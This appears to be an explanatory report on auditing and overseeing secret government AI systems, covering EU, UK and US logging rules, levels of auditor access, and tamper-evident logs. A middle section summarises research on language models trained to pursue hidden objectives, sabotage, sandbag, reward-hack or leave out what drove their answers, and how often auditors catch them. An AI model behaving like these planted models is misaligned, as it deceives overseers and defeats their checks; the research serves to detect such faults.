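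Regulators can inspect material that is kept secret from the public, and the Act handles one such case quite well. If a police force develops its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on police premises, and only regulatory staff with the right clearance may read it. But the force must give those staff immediate access, or a copy, when they ask. This addresses much of the worry about revealing sources and methods without letting the police refuse inspection.

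Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, have less direct access to documents. Under the amended Article 77, they request them from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. Where necessary, the authority must obtain anything it lacks from the provider or the police "without undue delay". An equality commission checking whether a tool misidentified black women more often would depend on how quickly the authority dealt with its request.

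### Logging who looked at whose data

An older EU law already requires some of the records that the AI Act leaves out. Article 25 of the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive covers police databases and other automated systems containing personal data, whether or not they use AI. Police must log each time they collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase this data. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, the identity of the officer and anyone who received the data. The data protection authority can demand the logs.

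The log fields that the AI Act requires for biometric systems do not include a justification. If an officer searched for a neighbour's face, the tool's log might show an ordinary ten-minute session. The log required by the directive should show which investigation the officer claimed to be working on, and an inspector could check whether that investigation existed.

But this logging has been slow to start. For systems set up before May 2016, member states could delay compliance until 2023, or in exceptional cases until May 2026. The directive also doesn't apply to national security work.

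The United Kingdom copied the duty into its Data Protection Act 2018, then removed the requirement to record a justification in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British police must still log the time of each consultation or disclosure and, as far as possible, who was responsible. The government argued that an officer who looks up data for a corrupt purpose is unlikely to type the real reason. That is true, and a field in which everyone types "police enquiry" wastes a lot of time. But a false reason can still be useful evidence. If officers have to enter a case number, an inspector can check it against the case file and catch anyone who made one up. Requiring a case number would probably have been better than dropping the field.

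The same British law lets ministers designate joint work by police and intelligence services. That work then falls under the intelligence services' separate data protection rules, which don't include the detailed logging duty that applies to police.

### The American carve-out

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, a category presumed to include many law enforcement uses, such as identifying suspects. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, and keep monitoring them for falling performance and harm to people's rights. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

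The memorandum covers monitoring in more detail than logs. It doesn't list the fields to record, unlike the EU's rules for face searches, so two agencies could both monitor their tools and still keep records that nobody could compare.

The memorandum also exempts AI that is part of a national security system. US law defines such systems broadly, including those used for intelligence, for commanding military forces, as an integral part of a weapon, or for other purposes critical to a military or intelligence mission. A face-matching tool at an airport would normally have to follow the memorandum, while the perimeter tool would probably be exempt.

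The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for the exempt systems in October 2024. It banned some uses and required risk assessments, monitoring and an annual inventory for other high-impact ones. The agencies themselves would do most of the checking. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the framework and told officials to review the policies that came from that order. This didn't cancel the framework directly, but its standing has been unclear since, and outsiders can't easily find out whether an intelligence agency still follows it.

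The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who must record what | Who may read it | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers build automatic logs into high-risk systems; providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Market surveillance authorities | Exclusively military, defence or national security uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 26, on searches of recorded footage | Police document each use in the case file and report every year | Market surveillance and data protection authorities | Sensitive operational data |
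| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Police log each consultation and disclosure, with the reason, the time and, where possible, the officer | Data protection authorities | National security work |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025 | Police log the same events without the reason | The data protection regulator | Intelligence services and designated joint work, under separate rules |
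| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies test, assess and monitor high-impact AI | Agency officials and OMB | National security systems; uses with a waiver |

### Who checks the systems that stay secret

Secret systems not covered by these laws still have overseers. Most of these overseers were set up before the current interest in AI, so they check agencies and legal powers, and examine an AI tool only when it affects one of those.

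In the United States, inspectors general audit departments from the inside. Their staff can hold security clearances, and they have a legal right to the department's records. Their independence is limited, because the defence secretary can stop an audit to protect intelligence or operational plans, although Congress must be told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025 with the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

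Legislative committees are further from the agencies. The intelligence committees in Congress can question officials in closed session and influence budgets. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does similar work for Parliament, but ministers can withhold some information from it. A committee can ask why an agency bought a tool and what it cost, but it would rarely have the staff to match 41 patrols with three logs.

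Courts can go into more detail, but usually only after someone brings a case. The main exception is surveillance, where agencies often need a court's approval before they start. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government, so its judges depend on officials to describe their own tools correctly.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, combines several of these roles. The commissioner's office oversees the use of surveillance powers by intelligence services, police and other public bodies. Judges in the office must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them. Inspectors later visit to examine the records, and the agencies must by law give them the information they need. If MI5 used a model to sort intercepted messages, the inspectors could ask how it worked. But the office's remit covers surveillance powers,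 so it wouldn't normally inspect the imagery tool on an army base.

Even an overseer with a right to every record can miss a serious problem, because its inspectors have to know which records to ask for. In February 2019 MI5 told the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled in January 2023 that the serious failings went back to late 2014. Inspectors had visited MI5 during those years, but the problem came out because MI5 reported it. Meanwhile, some judges had approved warrants believing that the safeguards were working.

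### How AI weakens these checks

The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book *The Double Black Box* (2025), calls such overseers "secrecy surrogates" because they privately do the checking that voters and journalists can't do in public. It argues that AI makes their job harder.

Government lawyers are often the first check on a secret operation, and sometimes the only one. A lawyer who doubts a proposed strike can ask the officer who planned it which facts mattered most, but learning which factors most affected an algorithm's output is much harder. The lawyer may also be unable to trace the training data, especially if a contractor collected it, and so can't tell if some of it came from a search that needed a warrant. Engineers, often without legal training, make choices with legal consequences when they decide what the system should prioritise.

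Congress had trouble overseeing technically complex secret programmes long before it had to deal with AI. One account describes its members as badly undereducated about AI, at least before mid-2023. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress set up, interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they didn't understand basic AI concepts. If only a few people in an agency can judge a tool, they may talk each other into using it.

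The Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some National Security Agency surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court. Officials made this mistake with software that didn't involve AI, so they will probably make more such mistakes with neural networks.

Using AI in secret operations can create what has been called "double unaccountability". After a secret drone strike, outsiders may not know whether the military or the CIA carried it out. If a model helped choose the target, even someone who knows which agency was responsible may not be able to tell whether the fault lay with the developer, the training data, the officer who relied on the output, or the official who approved the system. Contractors make responsibility even harder to trace, because freedom of information law doesn't apply to them.

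This argument relies on examples and reasoning about how institutions work, and it doesn't measure how often oversight fails. Parts of it also apply less to a well-documented system. The lawyer's problem with the algorithm resembles one that Cobbe and colleagues found courts had already solved for human officials, by reviewing the process instead of the official's mind. A tool that stores every image, score and threshold could leave better evidence than a tired analyst's memory. But somebody has to require those records and know how to read them, and the excerpt gives good reasons to doubt that the current overseers can do either without help.

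### A British proposal for bought-in systems

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, tried to provide some of that help. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) designed a process for deciding whether an agency should use a system built partly by outside companies. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

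They found three obstacles: agencies often knew less about a system than its supplier did, suppliers had little reason to disclose what they knew, and nobody had agreed who should carry out which checks. One participant called the origin of training data the "biggest issue". Agencies worried about poisoned or biased data, while copyright concerns stopped suppliers from being open about where the data came from.

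The proposal centres on a "system card", a file that the supplier and customer ideally write together. It covers the mission, legal compliance, the supply chain, performance, security and ethical questions. Some parts need updating as the system changes. For the imagery tool, the card would record who supplied the training images and how few of them showed fog. Written guidance would explain what evidence is good enough. The agency would train people with technical, legal and ethical skills to review the card, and use contract clauses to make reluctant suppliers disclose more. If a supplier refused to cooperate at all, the agency would have to collect the evidence itself.

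This would help with the lawyer's problem in the Miller Center excerpt, because the lawyer could look up the training data before a strike instead of trying to trace it afterwards. But it falls short of what advocates of independent oversight want, because the reviewers would work for the agency that wants the system or for government bodies that support it. The card would be more useful to those advocates if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors also read it and could compare what the agency had promised with what it did.

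Powell and Oswald tested their design only on hypothetical cases and didn't work through the legal conditions that apply to particular warrants. They recommended that agencies and suppliers try it on real systems straight away. No British intelligence agency appears to have published a completed card or announced that it uses the template, although one could be using it in secret. The Ministry of Defence set its own documentation rules in JSP 936 later that year, but those apply to defence, not to MI5 or GCHQ.

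### Outside audits of the developers

Some legislators and officials want auditors to examine the companies that build the models, whoever their customers are. Illinois legislators took up the idea in a bill, SB 315. At the White House on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could stop answering its auditor's questions.

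Outsiders can sometimes get quite deep access when a company agrees. After a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents, the research group METR and other outside investigators examined the agents' records and published their findings.

An audit of a developer covers only part of what happens in a secret deployment. An auditor cleared to read OpenAI's classifier logs would still need the warrants and case files, which the US defence department holds.

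## Whether an auditor needs to see inside the model

An auditor with every log and case file from a secret deployment might still not know how the model turned an image into a score of 0.87. Some people think this makes a real audit impossible. They argue that nobody can vouch for a model that nobody can explain, because its good results so far might depend on something that will change. Others reply that records of the inputs, the outputs, the version in use and the authority for each action are enough, just as a court can review an official's decision from written records.

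Verma and colleagues define auditability without requiring explainability, but they still call the opacity of complex models a significant barrier to auditing. These positions are compatible if different audit questions need different evidence.

The comparison with officials is also imperfect. An inspector can't make an officer take the same decision 500 times with one fact changed, but can easily do this with a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this as one reason AI systems are well suited to testing from outside. But people know roughly how officials go wrong: they get tired, take bribes or copy their colleagues. A model could pass every ordinary test and then fail because of a pattern in an image that no person would notice.

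### Five kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code and training data, and an auditor may have it with or without the other kinds. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. The same paper uses it for a limited view of the internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for logs, prompts and other records of a deployed system. It is clearer to list what the auditor can examine.

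The inspector can learn from documents alone why the base bought the perimeter tool, who chose the threshold and what the supplier tested. The supplier might report that the tool found 94% of vehicles near the fence. But the inspector couldn't check that figure using only documents, and if the trials took place in June, it might not hold in other seasons.

An inspector can check whether the tool misses vehicles in snow by querying the running system. The inspector runs 200 images of vehicles in snow through the tool and counts the misses. If there are 30, the true miss rate in similar images is probably between 10% and 20%. The inspector also needs a pass mark to turn this into a finding. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a claim of robustness has to name the system, the acceptable behaviour and the condition,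 because a good result under one condition isn't evidence about another. A tool that copes with snow could still fail in fog. The researchers derived their requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, but have not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

From logs of real use, an inspector can learn whether an analyst confirmed alert 0417, which version ran that night, and how often farm workers set off the tool. The real images in the logs also help the inspector choose realistic tests. But the inspector can't use the logs to find vehicles the tool missed unless the base also stored images that scored below the threshold.

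With the training data, the inspector could check whether the supplier trained the tool on images from one season, either by sorting the images by date or by looking at the trees in them. Querying the tool can only hint at this, because poor results in snow might come from a lack of winter images or from cameras that handle glare badly. The inspector could also check whether the training set already included their own test images, which would make the results look better than they should.

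Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. An inspector with both can calculate which small changes to an image would change the model's score most, instead of guessing. The inspector can also retrain a copy to see whether hidden abilities emerge. With a digital fingerprint of the weights, the inspector could confirm that the installed model is the one that passed the trials, without needing to understand how it works.

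The material an auditor might need is rarely all in one place. The base has the logs, the supplier has the training data, and either might have the weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says more generally that no single actor can see all of a complex system. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can often only query the most advanced models, and only if the developer agrees.

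### The planted objective

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, outside audits of leading models were voluntary and relied mostly on queries. They argued that queries were not enough. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. At the time, the argument rested mainly on what each technique could do in principle. Researchers have since tested it by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

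Developers often train a language model by using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers, and reward models have biases. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases of this kind and to keep that objective secret. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the techniques included behavioural tests, analysis of training data and interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal workings. Three teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, and the others relied heavily on samples of it.

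The data probably helped so much because it described the fault in words. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) credits the experiment with inspiring a technique in which researchers train a model on documents that describe a behaviour. Anyone who can search such documents may find the answer in them, while a team without them has to guess which of many topics to ask about. But a real supplier's data may contain no such description, so the experiment could exaggerate how much data would help an inspector. One team's failure is also weak evidence, since its members may have been less skilled or lacked other kinds of access too.

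### What later experiments found

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same puzzle to an AI agent in 2025. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents run in parallel. Searching the data and reading the internals were both key to its success. The researchers had also used this puzzle to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar one. Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the model, so outsiders can try their own methods on it.

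*AuditBench* is a much broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. One of these is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which would be a serious fault in a tool for intelligence analysts. An AI agent that could only chat with the models found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best auditing tool, it found the behaviour in 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

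Tools that read or altered the internals did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models trained hardest not to confess. Some tools led the agent to follow false leads. These results seem to weaken the case that auditors need internals, but they don't show that an ordinary user's access is enough. An inspector limited to the analyst's screen couldn't run the best query tool, which needs more access than a chat window offers. *AuditBench* also had no tool for searching training data, so it didn't retest the most striking result from 2025.

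An auditor with access to a model's weights may learn more by retraining the model than by reading its activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on seven *AuditBench* models. The researchers had screened 13 and dropped six that didn't show their planted behaviour clearly enough, so the method's record on subtler faults is unknown. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers compared models' activations with those of reference models and completely suppressed three planted objectives, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand. But they already had prompts that brought out each objective, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have.

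Querying a model works well when it misbehaves openly. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work openly and mixed them with two harmless ones. They used Petri, an automated auditor in which one model invents test scenarios for the target and another scores the results. A researcher who read Petri's reports and its most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's summaries and average scores alone would have exposed only one saboteur, because they obscured clear examples of sabotage among thousands of other transcripts. Hidden faults are harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which the auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two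 of five once they could train the models.

The results of automated queries also depend on how the auditor sets them up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) changed only the background material given to Petri's auditor model. They scored reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks) from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received records of the target's earlier behaviour. In another, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor received a real codebase. An agency that reported a low score without describing the set-up would therefore disclose very little, which supports Casper and colleagues' demand that auditors publish their methods and access.

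Overall, the argument for giving auditors training data and other outside information has held up better than the argument for letting them read the model's internals. But these experiments all used language models with planted faults, and a tool that scores images might be easier or harder to audit.

### What an explanation can prove

People who insist on explainable models often want to know why the tool raised a particular alert. For images, a common answer is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the score. The map might highlight a truck in the snow when the tool responded mainly to the headlights, in which case the tool could miss the same truck with its lights off. The inspector can check by darkening the headlights in a copy of the image and running the tool on it. If the score drops from 0.87 to 0.30, the map was misleading about what the tool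 had learned, even though it highlighted the right place.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard to language models. They reasoned that a good explanation should help people predict what a model will do when someone changes the prompt. Their software looked for unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts and sampled 30 responses to measure the effect of each edit. In one case, a model made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names. The researchers then asked other models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some of these models could use a tool that read the first model's activations, while others saw only the transcript.

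None of the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried improved the predictions. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The test may be somewhat unfair to the tools, because most of the behaviours were simple and anyone who can query the model could find the answer by running the edited prompt. Auditors tend to examine a model's internals when they can't run such a check. The researchers still think the tools are valuable, but they treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

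A monitor can find signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. Officials also give reasons that they thought of after making a decision.

An explanation can still be good evidence about the analyst. If the base stored the outline shown on the screen, and the outline surrounded a rock, the inspector would have grounds to ask why the analyst confirmed the alert.

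### Running a decision again

To test an explanation of a past decision, the inspector has to rerun the decision, and the result may differ. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and usually picks among them partly at random, so an analyst who asks twice whether an intercepted message is a threat could get different answers. The software's random choices come from a sequence determined by a starting number, called the seed.

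Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe other reasons a system may give a different result for the same input. Many systems search a store of documents before they answer, and its contents may have changed. The supplier may have updated the model without telling anyone, or sent the request to a different model. Even if nothing has changed, processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. This rarely matters, but an image that scored 0.8501 against a threshold of 0.85 might score 0.8499 the next time and raise no alert.

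To give an inspector the best chance of repeating a decision, the operator has to keep:

- the exact model version, preferably with a fingerprint of the weights as well as the product name
- the settings, such as the alert threshold and the amount of randomness, and the version of the surrounding software
- the whole input, including any instructions that the operator's software added to the analyst's question
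- the retrieved documents as they stood at the time, and any answers from other software
- the random seed

The full text that the software assembles for a language model may exist only while the model is running, so nobody can recover it later unless the software saved it. The weights last much longer, but an outside investigator may never get them.

Establishing which model answered is easier on an isolated military network, because the supplier can't silently replace a model that runs on the base's own machines. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the customer can record the version name, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify proof of which model actually answered as an unsolved problem for investigators who have only inputs and outputs. Keeping the retrieved documents is also awkward for an intelligence agency, because the record of each decision could contain another copy of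 a secret report.

A rerun can be useful even without the seed. Suppose the inspector submits the question about the intercepted message 30 times, and the model classifies the message as a threat in 18. The recorded answer is then plausible, but the analyst acted on an answer that the model gives only about 60% of the time. If the model never classifies the message as a threat, the inspector should ask whether the model, the documents or the record has changed. An exact match would support the record, but it wouldn't show that the answer was right.

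### Which questions need internal access

For the perimeter tool, the minimum access depends on the question.

| Question | Access needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did an analyst confirm each alert before a patrol left? | Logs of real use, including one that the tool doesn't write | Whether the analyst really looked |
| Does the tool miss vehicles in snow? | Queries with suitable images | How it does in conditions nobody tested |
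| Did the supplier train it on images from one season? | Training data, or reliable records of it | How much this affects its accuracy |
| Is the installed model the one that passed the trials? | A fingerprint of the weights | Whether the trials were any good |
| Why did the tool raise this alert? | The stored image and queries with edited copies | Causes that nobody thought to test |
| Does the tool contain a hidden fault? | Training data, queries, and weights that the auditor may retrain | Faults that the search missed |

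An auditor can check whether people followed the rules, and do most checks on accuracy, without seeing inside the model. People who compare auditing a model to auditing an official are largely right about these checks. Their argument is weaker for hidden faults, which matter more in security work because an adversary may have planted them. For example, an adversary could add doctored images to the training data so that the tool ignores any vehicle with a certain marking on its roof. The inspector's 200 snow images would almost certainly not include that marking. An auditor with access to the training data might find the doctored images, and one with access to the weights could search more systematically, but auditors' record so far suggests that finding nothing would not be very reassuring.

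Suppliers and agencies are reluctant to hand over weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through a restricted interface or in a secure room, so they can examine a model without taking a copy. For the perimeter tool, a cleared inspector could work on one of the base's own machines, provided the supplier had kept the training images and was willing to send them.

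## Whether the log can be trusted

An inspector who works on one of the base's machines also depends on the base's own logs. Those logs may lack the field needed to settle a question, someone may have edited them, or they may never have recorded the event. Good design deals fairly well with missing fields and later edits, but unrecorded events are a much harder problem.

### The record of one alert

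When an analyst confirms alert 0417, the imagery tool could write this record:

```
{"correlation_id":  "alert-0417",
 "alert_time":      "2026-02-11T02:14:07Z",
 "model":           "perimeter-model 4.2",
 "software":        "imagery-tool 7.1.3",
 "image_hash":      "c41e...9a",
 "score":           0.87,
 "threshold":       0.85,
 "analyst":         "analyst-118",
 "decision":        "confirmed",
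 "decision_source": "console click",
 "decision_time":   "2026-02-11T02:14:31Z",
 "authority":       "standing order, version 3"}
```

The model and the software have separate fields because either can change without the other. The image hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole image. An inspector who receives the stored image can recompute the hash to check that this is the image the tool scored. The decision source shows whether the decision came from an analyst's click or a sixty-second timeout. The patrol order comes later, so the dispatch software writes it in a separate entry with the same correlation identifier. Without that identifier, the inspector would have to match alerts to patrols by time, which goes wrong when two alerts arrive within a minute of each other.

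This record includes the threshold but not who chose it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts such decisions in the same log as the technical events. Its design has entries for approvals, for waivers (permission to depart from a normal control, within stated limits) and for attestations, such as a statement that testing is complete. Each entry records who made the decision, why, and what it covers. An industry could also add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment entry. A base could use a similar rule to catch a threshold that was changed without prior approval.

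Engineers probably won't record all of this unless somebody asks. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 public GitHub projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to specialised responsible-AI libraries, only 118, or 2.1%, dealt with fairness, and the developers generally did not log the fairness measurements. Suppliers of security software may behave differently, but a base that wants to know how often its tool flags farm workers should require that measurement in the contract.

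### What an agent adds

An agent that calls tools needs a longer record, because it chooses its actions and often acts on someone else's authority. Suppose an agent defends a government network by blocking addresses at the firewall. Besides the time, versions and correlation identifier, its record should include:

- the tool it called, the version of that tool's interface, and the exact arguments, such as the address and how long to block it
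- the permission that covered the action, who issued it and when it expires
- the person on whose behalf it acted, and any other agents in between
- the material it had read earlier in the session
- what it requested, what the controls let through, and what the tool returned

The chain of people and agents behind an action is easy to lose. Tallam describes a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, whose tool calls a third. Ordinary access-control software usually records only the most recent caller. If the firewall log did the same, an inspector could see which agent had blocked a hospital's address but not which officer's request had started the process.

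The session history matters because some rules depend on it. An agent that has read secret material may have to stop sending messages outside the network, even if each message would otherwise be allowed. Controls can also narrow or change a request instead of refusing it, so the record must include both the original request and the modified one.

### Chaining the entries together

Engineers usually use a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length value, to make later edits to a log visible. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

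A hash chain applies this function to each record together with the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ joins the two inputs end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every earlier one.

Suppose the tool confirmed alert 0503 by timeout, and someone later changes the record to name an analyst. The inspector recomputes the chain from h₀. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

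| Record | Hash in the log | Hash the inspector computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert 0502, rejected by analyst 118 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Alert 0503, confirmed by timeout (now "by analyst 118") | 8c07 | d952 |
| 3. Patrol order for alert 0503 | 51be | 0e7a |
| 4. Alert 0504, rejected by analyst 118 | a6d4 | 77c3 |

The first mismatch is at record 2, where the forger made the change. If the forger replaces 8c07 with d952, record 2 passes but record 3 fails, because the tool computed 51be from the old value. The forger has to recompute every later hash as well.

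Ojewale and colleagues built a prototype of this design as a small open-source Python library. It attaches to common software for training and serving models, and people can enter approvals from a command line. A verifier replays the chain and reports how many entries it checked and where the first mismatch occurred. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but give no measurements, so it is unclear how the design would perform in a busy agency.

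### Why someone else must hold a checkpoint

The log's owner can easily change a record and recompute the hashes from that point on. If a day's log has 10,000 records and the owner changes number 6,000, only 4,001 hashes need recomputing, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. The new chain then passes the verifier. The owner can also delete the last fifty records, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain reveals whether anyone has truncated it, but replaying reveals records missing from the end only if the auditor knows what the last hash should be.

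The usual remedy is a signed checkpoint. Every midnight, the base digitally signs the number of records and the latest hash, and sends this checkpoint to the inspector's office. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In May the inspector recomputes February's chain and compares the result with the checkpoint. If the base has since changed, removed or inserted a record from before the checkpoint, the hashes will differ, and the base can't easily deny its own signature.

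The base could still rewrite any entry made since the last checkpoint, so daily checkpoints leave it up to a day to alter the record. It could also keep two versions of the log and give a different checkpoint to each of two overseers, who would discover this only by comparing them. Checkpoints therefore make tampering evident within these limits, but they don't make a log "tamper-proof", the term suppliers sometimes use.

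### Proving one entry among 10,000

To check a single record in a chain, an inspector may have to replay thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each of the day's 10,000 records, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5,000 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until, after 14 rounds, only one hash is left, called the root. (When a round has an odd number of hashes, the software can pair the last one with itself.) The base signs the root and gives it to the inspector's office as a checkpoint.

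To prove that the record of alert 0417 was in that day's log, the base supplies the record and the 14 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. The inspector hashes the record, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues to the top. If the final value matches the signed root, the record was in the log when the base signed it. Fourteen hashes are enough for a log of up to 16,384 (2¹⁴) records, because each round halves the number of hashes. Thirteen would cover only 8,192. With SHA-256, the 14 hashes take up 448 bytes.

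The inspector can verify one record without reading the other 9,999, which is particularly useful in security work. But this check proves only that the record is in the log. To show that no unconfirmed patrol took place that day, the inspector would still need the whole log and some reason to believe it was complete.

### What no seal can reveal

A hash chain or hash tree still passes verification if the imagery tool never logged an alert, or if it logged "confirmed by analyst 118" when nobody was at the console. It also can't protect a record until the software adds it, so a power failure can erase a record that is still in the computer's memory.

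Better storage design can largely solve the power-failure problem. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) starts from the tradeoff between speed and preserving evidence. Software responds faster if it approves an action before saving the record, but a crash at that moment can erase the evidence of an action that has already happened. Waiting for the disk keeps the evidence but slows the response.

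Beshane built a prototype that checks requests against a policy, records each decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a sequence number and a field stating whether the record is durable, meaning that the computer had confirmed writing it to storage. In "buffered" mode the software doesn't wait for the disk, and the receipt says so. The two synchronised modes wait. These are the median results on one Apple computer, with four workers sending requests at once:

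| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, synchronised (two versions) | 16.0 ms | 240 and 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system over 100 times slower. More workers didn't help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. But it still handled 240 requests a second, or about 20 million a day, which is some 2,000 times the number of images from the base's cameras. An analyst wouldn't notice a delay of 16 milliseconds after a click, so the base has little reason to buffer its records. A system that sorts 20,000 intercepted messages a second couldn't wait for the disk to save each one. It might save them in batches, although Beshane didn't measure that.

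The receipt also gives people outside the security unit evidence that the record existed. The dispatch software could refuse to issue a patrol order until it received a receipt marked durable, and the communications section could keep the receipts. If the matching record later went missing, the security unit would have to explain why its own system had signed a receipt for it.

The prototype stops accepting requests if it can't write to the log. This protects the evidence by preventing gaps, but a base can't stop sending patrols because a disk is full. It would need an emergency procedure, perhaps a paper form that two people sign, and an inspector would want to know how often staff used it.

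For longer-term checking, Beshane groups records into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each and signs a statement that includes the hash of the previous statement. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking that one record belonged to a batch took about 4 microseconds. The auditor has to get the public key separately from the log, because a forger could sign a false log with a new key and store that key beside it.

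These measurements come from a single researcher's prototype, which applied one simple text-matching policy on one machine. An earlier paper about the system reported performance that its released software did not reproduce, and Beshane rebuilt it with narrower claims. The new version doesn't establish that the model ran correctly, that the caller gave the right user identity, or that the disk will survive a fire. Its "durable" record is stored on only one computer, so the disk failure that destroyed the base's console record would have destroyed the prototype's record too.

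### When the agent's software keeps the only record

Omitted and false entries are hardest to catch when the audited system writes the only account of what it did. Dai and colleagues, whose experiment with 28 falsified records showed that a hash chain doesn't stop its writer from entering false records, also reviewed sixteen frameworks for building agents. They found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log written by that same software, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the test.

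Dai and colleagues tested whether three AI models and a panel of people would notice when a record was wrong. The records came from coding tasks that lasted up to seven minutes. They were useful for diagnosis, since the models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had a record to read, but in 17% or less when they had only the final code.

Detecting alterations was much harder. The researchers took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or invented. They refined the alterations until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copy when given both versions side by side.

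| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

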